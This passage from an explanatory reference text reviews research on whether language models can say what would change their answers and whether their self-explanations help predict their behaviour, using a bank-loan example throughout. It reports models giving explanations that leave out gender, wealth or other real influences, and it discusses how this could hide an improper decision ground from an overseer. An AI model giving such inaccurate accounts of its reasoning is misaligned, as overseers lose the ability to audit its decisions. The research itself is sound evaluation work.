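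But the models could often identify a test for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them the same application under four names and asked for a ranking, the result was a tie every time. When an open question asked what the request was for, 89 percent of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models also tied every set in which only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties may simply mean that the applications were otherwise identical. Either way, such a direct comparison could not reveal a preference. The researchers therefore also mixed the names among applications of varying quality, which the models rarely identified as a test. They still found no significant racial difference, although for loans and emergency care this test could have missed a small one.

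## Language models asked what would have changed their answer

The auditors in these studies edited résumés and loan applications themselves, but a reviewer can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that makes the same decisions. The model refuses the applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings. The reviewer asks for a version of her application that it would have approved, and the model returns the same application with $30,000 in savings.

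A changed input that a model itself offers is a self-generated counterfactual. It can look exactly like a nearest counterfactual, which a search program returns only after running the model on it. A language model usually writes its reply without first running itself on the changed application, so its counterfactual is a prediction about its own behaviour and can be wrong.

### The test and the fresh context

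Researchers test such a counterfactual in three steps:

1. The model answers a question about the original input.
2. The researcher asks it for a changed input that would have led it to a different answer.
3. The researcher gives the changed input to the same model in a fresh context and asks the original question again.

If the answer in the last step is the one the model was aiming for, the counterfactual is valid.

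A language model's context is all the text it takes into account when it writes, including earlier messages in the conversation. If the reviewer stayed in the same conversation and asked, "Would you approve this version?", the context would include the original refusal and the request for a version that the model would approve. The model might say yes only because that fits the conversation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, consider a separate run essential because the original prediction could otherwise bias the result. A separate run is also closer to what the reviewer wants to know about, since the model will receive the next applicant's form without that conversation.

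Mayne and colleagues credit Madsen, Chandar and Reddy with introducing self-generated counterfactuals in 2024. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* that Madsen's group also asked models to name the most important words in a text and to mask them. The group concluded that the faithfulness of all these explanations depended heavily on the model and the data.

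Randl and colleagues ran a similar test on three small models with 2 to 8 billion adjustable weights. The models classified 200 short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative, and sorted 200 food recall notices into six types of hazard. The researchers then asked the model to edit each text so that its assessment would change, altering as few words as possible. In one lukewarm review, a model replaced "Alas, these are only hints" with "And indeed, these are more than just hints."

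On the film reviews, the two larger models produced valid counterfactuals 94 and 95 percent of the time, and the smallest did so 39 percent of the time. On the food recalls, the models succeeded only 11 to 41 percent of the time. They could find the word that mattered but often failed to change it usefully. Two of them put asterisks around "salmonella" for emphasis. The third replaced it with "E. coli", which is also a biological hazard, so the notice stayed in the same category. Randl and colleagues suggest telling the model which category to aim for. The film reviews have only two categories, so the target is obvious, which may partly explain why the models did better on them.

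### Seven models on three complete datasets

Running the model afresh on a changed input can show that the input is valid, but not that the change is as small as possible. That requires knowing the nearest counterfactual, and nobody can search every possible film review to find it. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using a set of possible inputs small enough to test in full.

They built three datasets, each containing every combination of a few features:

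- Income: from a person's age and education, predict whether she earns more than $50,000 a year. There are 80 ages and 24 levels of education, which gives 1,920 combinations.
- House prices: from floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, predict whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (1,600 combinations).
- Heart disease: from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, predict whether a patient has the disease (1,936 combinations).

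The researchers put each combination into a short text and collected the model's prediction, which gave them its whole decision boundary. When the model later produced a counterfactual, they could look up its earlier prediction for that input, made in a separate context. The predictions didn't need to be true of real people or houses, because the test measured only whether the model could find its own boundary.

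They measured the size of a change with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results over all features. Floor area ranges from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so removing 500 square feet is a change of about 5 percent of the range. With the other three features unchanged, the distance is about 0.013. The number of bedrooms ranges from one to five, so removing one bedroom is a change of a quarter of the range and counts nearly five times as much.

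Besides validity, Mayne and colleagues report two measures of minimality. Excess distance is how much farther the model's counterfactual lies from the original than the nearest counterfactual does, averaged over the model's valid counterfactuals. A value of 1 would mean an overshoot as large as the distance from one extreme of the dataset to the other. Exact match is the share of all cases in which the model found a nearest counterfactual.

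They asked for counterfactuals using two prompts. In one, they asked only for a revision that would have changed the model's answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest such revision, one that would "fall just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explained how to calculate the distance. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that were valid under each prompt.

| Model | Income, any change | Income, smallest change | Houses, any change | Houses, smallest change | Heart disease, any change | Heart disease, smallest change |
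|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% | 50% | 100% | 15% | 100% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 15% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89% | 11% | 92% | 13% | 94% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93% | 10% | 78% | 21% | 91% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 67% | 100% | 18% | 100% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 52% | 100% | 19% | 100% | 19% |
| o3 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 40% | 100% | 32% |
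| Average | 97% | 36% | 96% | 20% | 98% | 27% |

When any change would do, the models nearly always succeeded, but their changes were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was valid every time. Its average excess distance was 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease, so on the last dataset it overshot on average by half the greatest possible distance. When it needed a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, 46 percent of the time. Exact matches averaged 2.9 percent across all models and datasets.

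When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. Exact matches rose to an average of 14.9 percent, but no model exceeded 32 percent on any dataset. The valid counterfactuals were now very close to the boundary, with an excess distance of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. Over half of o3's valid counterfactuals on each dataset were exact matches. Mayne and colleagues doubt that this shows precision, because a model that always makes a tiny change will succeed when the original input is already next to the boundary and fail otherwise. On the income data, asking for the smallest change reduced exact matches for both DeepSeek models, from 19.7 to 4.2 percent for the larger one.

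Each kind of failure would affect the bank's reviewer differently. If the model replied that it would have approved the applicant with savings of $200,000, that would be true, but the reviewer would learn almost nothing about where the boundary is. If it replied that savings of $26,000 would have been enough, the reviewer would be misinformed, because the applicant's score would still be only $205,000 and the model would refuse her again. The second reply is also more believable because it sounds precise.

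Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the test. They tried three other distance measures and twenty rewordings of each prompt on Llama 3.3 70B, and no version produced counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal. They also repeated the main experiment at a higher temperature, which makes a model's replies more random, and got similar results.

### Why the models missed their own boundaries

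Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause by checking three things that a model would need in order to succeed.

If a model's predictions changed with every rewording of the question, a counterfactual could fail by chance. To test this, the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways and mapped Llama 3.3 70B's decision boundary for each. The predictions varied only in a narrow strip around the boundary, and 91.4 percent of the counterfactuals that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings.

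A model also has to compare distances. The researchers gave each model a house and four alternatives, and asked which alternative was closest by Gower's distance. Random guessing would score 25 percent. The models that don't reason at length scored between 58 and 72 percent, so arithmetic may have held them back. The two DeepSeek models scored 99 and 100 percent, and o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 trials. These models still failed the main task, so poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation.

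Finally, a model has to predict its own answer to a changed input. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while working on the house-price task. A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The model considered several candidates and compared their distances competently, but it never explicitly tried to predict its own answer. It often mentioned the decision boundary of some external model that it could not examine.

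In one trace, the model had predicted a price above $1.5 million for a house of 8,000 square feet with one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors. To bring the price down, it reasoned that larger homes and those with more bathrooms usually cost more, and settled on 2,000 square feet, two bathrooms and two floors. This reasoning is sensible as a description of the property market, but it doesn't describe how the model makes its predictions.

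The researchers then told the model explicitly to predict its own answers. For at least five candidate revisions, it had to imagine receiving the revision in a new context, predict its answer, and adjust the revision accordingly. It then had to choose the closest one that it expected to work. The model followed the steps, but validity on the house-price data rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and the average excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. The researchers noticed that many of the model's predictions about itself were wrong.

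They suggest this may be because ordinary training rewards a model for knowledge of the world and for solving problems, but never for predicting its own output in a separate context. They think accurate self-prediction will probably require new training objectives.

The traces also suggest another explanation, though this is an inference and not a finding of the study. When asked what would have changed its answer, the model may be reporting what would have changed the fact. "A smaller house would cost less" is a statement about houses and doesn't locate the boundary where this model's answer changes. This would account for both kinds of failure. A model that can identify the right direction but not the location of its boundary can be sure of crossing it with an enormous change, but can only guess whether a small change is enough.

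The evidence for this is limited. The traces come from one model, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how faithfully such traces represent a model's reasoning. Four of the seven models wrote no long traces. One could test the idea by giving each model's counterfactuals to a different model of similar ability. If those counterfactuals changed the other model's answers just as often, they would probably come from general knowledge rather than information specific to the model that wrote them.

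If the explanation is right, it matters most to an overseer looking for improper grounds. Suppose the bank's language model had learned to approve everyone with a safety deposit box. When asked what would have changed a refusal, its answer might be higher savings, based on general information about lending. The reviewer could run the application with higher savings, see it approved, and never learn that having a box also leads to approval.

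### Larger models and easier texts

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) reach a more encouraging conclusion in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten models from two families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. The two tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and entailment, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a short text. Each model then edited the text to change its own answer, and the researchers ran the model again on the edited text.

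They call the share of successful edits faithfulness. This reference calls it validity, because an edit can change an answer without revealing what the original answer depended on. A counterfactual can also be valid when the original answer was wrong, as in an example that accompanies their prompts. The model wrongly says that a dog chasing a ball follows from "An animal is running outside," and its answer changes to no when the animal becomes a cat.

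Each doubling in model size was associated with an increase in validity of about 12 percentage points, after controlling for task, model family and prompt. The table gives validity under the simplest prompt.

| Model | Film reviews | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 55% |
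| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success. The two results can be reconciled, because most of the improvement in the table comes by 7 or 8 billion weights, and the smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion. At 12 points per doubling, the roughly three doublings from 8 billion to 70 billion weights would add some 37 points, but the Llama models gained only 2 points on film reviews and 22 on entailment. From Qwen 32B to Qwen 72B, validity barely changed on either task.

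The two studies also measure different things. Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal edits, but they could measure only how much of the original text survived, not how far the edit went past the decision boundary. They don't claim to have found the smallest possible edits. In their example of a successful edit, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This edit is certain to work, much like o3's choice of the largest house in the dataset. High validity on film reviews is therefore compatible with the results of Mayne and colleagues, whose models also gave valid counterfactuals nearly every time when there was no limit on how much they could change.

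The tasks may also differ in whether a model can predict its own answer from general knowledge. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" makes a review more positive, so a model that classifies reviews competently can predict its answer from a general knowledge of English. General knowledge isn't enough to predict whether the model's own cutoff for a $1.5 million house is 6,000 or 6,500 square feet. The prompts and results from Kalyvas and colleagues fit this reading. The prompts asked for a text that "the classifier" would label differently, without saying that the model was the classifier, and the two largest Qwen models still produced texts that changed their own answers more than nine times out of ten.

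### Prompts that make explanations look better

Kalyvas and colleagues also checked whether the models changed the parts of a text that people consider important. Human annotators had marked passages in the datasets as evidence for the correct label, and the researchers calculated the share of each model's edits that fell within these passages. Larger models again did better. For Llama on film reviews, the share rose from 33 percent in the smallest model to 50 percent in the largest, averaged over prompts. Even the largest models in both families made roughly half of their edits outside the marked passages.

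They interpret this as a sign that larger models rely on evidence closer to what people use. It may only mean that larger models are better at guessing what people would find important. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, overlap with human evidence measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

Validity and overlap with human evidence were most often highest under different prompts. Besides the simplest prompt, the researchers tried one that kept the original answer in the conversation while the model wrote its counterfactual. A third, rationale-guided prompt had the model first list the words that had caused its answer and then change only some of those words. The rationale-guided prompt gave the best overlap with human evidence in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, and kept the text closest to the original in 15 of 20. Keeping the original answer in the conversation gave the highest validity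 in 12 of 20.

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the rationale-guided prompt makes explanations look better but less faithful, which their figures only partly support. Compared with the simplest prompt, it lowered validity in 9 of the 20 combinations and raised it in 11, and average validity was slightly higher, at 62.9 percent against 61.8. But for the three largest Qwen models, validity fell on both tasks, including a drop from 94 to 83 percent for Qwen 72B on film reviews. A reviewer who judged those models' explanations by appearance would have chosen the prompt that produced valid explanations less often.

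These results apply to counterfactuals. Free-prose explanations may be more useful in other ways, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they help predict what a model will do.

### Medical cases and newer models

In medicine, general knowledge can be enough for a model to say exactly what would change its answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 multiple-choice questions from a US medical licensing exam. One question asks for the first dose of the blood thinner heparin for a patient who weighs 50 kg. The correct dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. When asked for a small change that would make 3,000 units correct, MedGemma 27B doubled the patient's weight, and its answer then changed to 3,000 units. The formula determines the correct dose for any weight, so a model that applies it when answering can also use it to predict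 its own answer.

However, only 228 of 900 counterfactuals, or 25 percent, were valid. MedGemma did best, with 63 percent valid, though it answered 87 percent of the original questions correctly. In one failure, GPT-4o mini had to change the case of a young man with a bowel disease so that a different biopsy finding would be the right answer. It changed the patient to a young woman, which did not change the right answer.

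This test is stricter than the others, so its 25 percent is not directly comparable with the other results. The counterfactual had to lead to one particular answer out of several, and the change had to be medically plausible and limited in scope. Purkayastha and colleagues set the target as the first listed option that differed from the model's answer, and for some questions there may be no small change that leads to that option. Two AI models, mostly GPT-4o mini, judged plausibility, and no clinicians checked their judgments.

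The six models include MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-4.7 Flash, which are newer than any in the other studies. No comparable test of the leading models of late 2026 seems to have been published. Those models are now well ahead of the ones Mayne and colleagues studied, so the failure rates they found may no longer apply. The problem may still persist, since the more capable models in their comparison did not clearly do better. A bank that uses a newer model could repeat the test on its own applications, because the test requires only access to the model.

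### Asking several times and checking

A model's guesses about what would have changed its answer can be useful even if many are wrong, as long as somebody checks them. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier work to models of up to 70 billion weights and again found that many counterfactuals were invalid. They propose generating several candidates at a high temperature, so that they differ, and running the model on each. They also give a formula for estimating how many tries this takes. On average, the procedure was 16 times faster than SHAP, a widely used method that scores how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction.

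A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the number of tries, though it is not their formula. If each candidate has a chance p of being valid, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n candidates is valid is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At o3's 40 percent success rate on house prices, six tries give a 95 percent chance of at least one success, while Llama 3.3 70B, at 10 percent, needs 29 tries. The number of tries needed could be higher, because a model that misjudges its boundary for one house may well repeat the mistake on every try.

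In this procedure, the model only proposes candidates, and the reviewer relies on fresh runs to test them. This ensures validity but not minimality, since the first candidate that works may be far beyond the boundary. When the change involves numbers, the reviewer can narrow it down by repeated halving, much as the solver-based search does. If the bank's model approves the applicant with savings of $200,000 and refuses her with $26,000, eight more runs will locate the boundary to within $700.

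The result is the smallest change in savings that would change the model's answer, provided that the answer switches only once between the two amounts. A smaller change in salary, or in something the model never mentioned, might also change the answer.

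## Whether written explanations help predict a model's other answers

A language model that cannot locate its own decision boundary may still write an explanation that helps a reviewer predict its other decisions. Suppose the bank's language model refuses the applicant who earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000, and explains that a dollar of savings counts five times as much as a dollar of salary. The next applicant earns $90,000 and has saved $20,000. Under that weighting, her higher salary adds 15,000 to the score and her lower savings take off 25,000. She is further from approval than the first applicant, so the model should refuse her too. The reviewer can make this prediction without knowing the $225,000 threshold, which the explanation leaves out.

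Counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to related inputs. To measure it, researchers reverse the procedure for self-generated counterfactuals. They choose the changed input themselves, ask the observer to predict the model's answer, and then run the model to check the prediction.

### Predicting an answer that the explanation does not give away

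*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) compared how often a simulator, a second model that stands in for the reader, could predict a model's output with and without the model's explanation. But an explanation can give the output away, as when anyone who reads "her savings were too low" can guess that the model refused her. The paper therefore grouped cases by whether the simulator could predict the output from the explanation alone, measured the benefit of the explanation in each group, and averaged the two results.

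*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) evaluates a model's explanation by whether it helps a reader predict the model's answers to other inputs. The explanation must be general, so that it applies beyond the original input, and precise, so that the reader's predictions match what the model does. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

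Predictions about free-text answers are harder to test. A reader might correctly expect a news summary to mention the opening ceremony of the Olympics, but nobody could predict the summary's exact wording.

### Whether explanations mention what mattered

A simpler test is whether explanations mention what influences the answer. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions, then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its new explanation contained the inserted word.

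In one case, Qwen2.5-72B was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while somebody else entered a building. It assigned a 99.8 percent probability to the answer that the text did not settle whether the man was outdoors. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", it assigned a 93.8 percent probability to the answer that he was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the colour.

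An earlier test looked only at how often explanations mention the words that changed the answer, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replaced this with the correlation between a word's influence and its mention. Siegel and colleagues propose a version that needs only yes-or-no data. Suppose researchers insert 100 words, of which 10 change the answer. The explanations mention 6 of these 10 words and 18 of the other 90. The correlation is

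(6 × 72 − 4 × 18) / √(10 × 90 × 24 × 76) ≈ 0.28.

If the explanations mentioned influential and harmless words equally often, the correlation would be 0.

One weakness of the measure is that it depends on how rare influential words are. In one of the datasets, only 1.4 percent of insertions changed Qwen's answer. Even if explanations mentioned 60 percent of the influential words and only 20 percent of the harmless ones, the correlation would be only about 0.12. When influential words are this rare, the measure favours short explanations, because mentioning harmless words greatly lowers the correlation.

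Siegel and colleagues therefore also asked models for explanations of several lengths and measured how well, overall, the explanations' mentions separated words that influenced the answer from words that didn't. They evaluated 75 models from 13 families, and larger models did better within each family. But inserting adjectives is a narrow test, and *The Probabilities Also Matter* acknowledges that its method ignores synonyms and does not check whether an explanation is logical.

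### Editing whole concepts

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) edit concepts rather than single words. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model still chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

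The method gives each concept in a question two scores. The first is its causal effect, or how much the model's answers shift when another model edits that concept and leaves the rest of the question alone. The second is how often the model's explanations present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores.

Matton and colleagues scored three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams:

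| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, the margins of error overlap widely, and the individual cases are more informative than the ranking. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was generally incompetent. Both GPT models nearly always declined to choose, and their explanations cited the ambiguity of the question. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but the models frequently picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth was therefore part of the reason they had declined to choose, and their explanations left this out.

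A model can also score high even when its explanations have a serious fault. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social bias questions, but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's did.

### Normalised simulatability gain

Correlation measures only what explanations mention. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether a reader can use them. A predictor, which is another language model, sees a question, the answer that the model under test gave, and a slightly different question. It predicts the answer to the second question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The score is

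normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 80 percent with them, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, which is a score of about 0.33. A score of 1 means that predictors are always right when they have explanations, and a negative score means that explanations make them less accurate.

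The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets describe each person by a few features and ask, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five different models served as predictors.

Explanations helped predict every model's other answers. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows results for some of the models, including how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

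| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Larger Qwen models gave better explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Most of the remaining errors were not due to randomness in the models' answers. A predictor that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8 percent, more than twice what the explanations achieved.

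These results are compatible with the failures Mayne and colleagues found when they asked models for the smallest change that would alter their answers. A reader can learn from an explanation which features matter and in which direction without learning exactly where the model's answer changes, and for many pairs of cases that is enough to predict the answer.

### Whether models know something special about themselves

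Part of the gain has little to do with the content of the explanation. When the model had given the same answer to both questions, predictors wrongly expected a change 17 to 39 percent of the time without the explanation and 12 to 20 percent of the time with it. Almost any sensible argument for the original answer might lead a predictor to expect the same answer again.

The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same original answer. The table gives the normalised gain for the top three models of each family.

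| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

A model's own explanation always helped predictors more, but another model's explanation gave 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. Most of the benefit was therefore not specific to the model being predicted.

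One pair of cases shows where the difference can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a low-paid employee in an entry-level sales job would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for less than two years, while Claude's emphasized her low salary for her age and education. In the changed case, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer in the changed case when they read that model's explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other model's explanation.

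The paper interprets the advantage as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the hypothesis more precisely: with the right prompting, a model can access internal computations that observers cannot reliably recover from its behaviour.

An explanation could help a reader predict GPT-5.2's other answers even if the model had not examined how it reached the original one. For example, GPT-5.2 may have learned that new employees often resign, and this belief could shape both its prediction and its explanation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a related possibility for tests in which models predict their own outputs. A model might simply work out what it would answer and report that.

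Other evidence is mixed. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), one experiment found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on the same behavioural data. Another found that models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that similarity between models largely explained an apparent advantage in such judgments.

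Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign of privileged access. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports evidence for a different kind of privileged access. As training changed a model's behaviour, its descriptions of itself changed to match, even though the training examples still described the old behaviour.

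The size of the effect matters more to the bank's reviewer than the dispute does. In these tests, an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer would have been nearly as useful, so a convincing and helpful explanation is weak evidence that the model has reported its own reasons.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8 to 15.1 percent across the ten models listed. The definition does not require that any predictor would have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may simply have been hard to predict.

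In other cases, the explanation would clearly lead a reader to predict the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should continue ahead or swerve. If the car continued, it would hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerved, it would kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. The model chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people. The researchers then swapped only the genders, so that continuing would kill four women in the car, and the model chose to swerve into the men.

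A reader who believed the explanation would have expected the car to continue both times. Both choices do, however, lead to the men's deaths. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part. Rerunning both versions many times would show how much.

The misleading cases did not generally involve protected characteristics. When the models predicted income, for example, changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their race, sex or age made almost no difference. This suggests that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant features, although it does not rule out concealed bias in individual cases.

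### Real records and one-feature edits

In one such case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White executive who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year. In its long explanation, it treated her occupation as the dominant factor and discussed the gender pay gap, but did not mention race or marital status. It predicted that an otherwise identical woman who was Black and divorced earned less.

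An auditor would want to know which change mattered, but the pair cannot show this because race and marital status changed together. Changing each one alone would separate their effects, as in Matton and colleagues' method.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* allows two changes at once because single edits cannot show how features work in combination and can produce impossible people. When its researchers applied Matton and colleagues' method to a breast cancer record, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, and they acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated.

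To avoid such cases, the researchers looked for existing records that differed from the original in one or two features. Even these records may describe unrealistic combinations, because the paper lists the employee dataset as synthetic and a program generated the driving dilemmas.

Even a genuine record does not show what would happen to the original person. Suppose the bank's files contain a plausible customer who resembles the refused applicant, earns $85,000 and has saved $26,000. Her score is 85,000 + 5 × 26,000 = $215,000, so the model refuses her. But if the refused applicant got a raise to $85,000, the applicant's savings would grow to $28,000 and the model would approve her. The customer has saved less because her personal factor is $500, while the applicant's is $2,500. An explanation could therefore help the reviewer predict this customer's refusal without helping the reviewer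 predict the effect of a raise.

A changed input that matches real data is realistic, but it may not show what an intervention would cause. An intervention can change several features, since getting a degree can affect a person's job, salary and working hours. Similar real records are the natural test for a reviewer who wants to predict the model's decisions about other applicants. Changing a single feature is better for finding out what the model relies on, even when the edited person could not exist. Advice to an applicant needs a causal model.

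### How the questions and the predictor affect the result

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used general-knowledge questions such as whether all birds fly. They changed the questions, for example by replacing "all" with "some", substituting a related word, or adding a fact. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker predictor by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The type of question that best showed a benefit differed between the two predictors.

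These gains are much larger than the 4 to 11 points in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but they may partly reflect the scoring. On one type of question, the weaker predictor was right only 40.5 percent of the time without an explanation, which is worse than chance. It could decline to guess, so explanations may have made it answer more often as well as more accurately. The 28 people in the study had to guess every time, and explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their confidence rose considerably.

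Some kinds of explanation also help more than others. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The predictor then guessed the model's answer to another question about the same passage. A short justification written after the answer raised exact matches by 3 to 4 points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised them by 18 to 24 points. Much of the larger gain came from information about the passage, since Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama's own answers and still by 18.2 points on average when predicting other models' answers.

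*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found the opposite for Qwen models on its own datasets, where the explanations written for users were more helpful than the reasoning traces. The traces were over five times as long, which may have made the useful parts harder to find. A reviewer cannot assume that a longer account is more informative.

Karvonen and colleagues had less encouraging results with unexpected behaviour. They searched for it in real conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code 26 times out of 30. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misread the code once in 30. They then trained models to explain such cases. The resulting explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident but often wrong claims about the effects of specific edits.

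The results may differ partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. In a medical record with around ten features, general knowledge suggests which ones matter, so an explanation that follows it will often be right. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was surprising, so general knowledge was less useful. It is similarly less useful to an overseer looking for an improper ground for a decision, such as the safety deposit box.

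### What a model as predictor can hide

Using language models as predictors allows thousands of tests, but the models may ignore the explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers. They chose cases so that the classifier was wrong half of the time, which meant a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50 percent. Predictors given only the task and the category names scored above 70 percent on several datasets, and explanations added little.

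In one comparison, the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One explanation presented words such as "teeth" and "dentistry" as evidence for "dentist", and another presented "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. The predictor did equally well with both, apparently because it answered the question itself instead of working out what the classifier would do.

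Hiding the category names creates a different problem, because a predictor that sees only "Class 0" can be helped by an explanation that just reveals that Class 0 means "surgeon". A sham explanation that did this outperformed every real method. Poché and colleagues recommend using several predictors, testing more cases in which the model is wrong, and including such a sham for comparison.

Normalised simulatability gain subtracts a predictor's accuracy without the explanation, so good guesses alone do not raise the score. The score still depends on the predictor. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations improved accuracy by 11 to 12 points for the three weaker predictors and by about 5 points for the two stronger ones.

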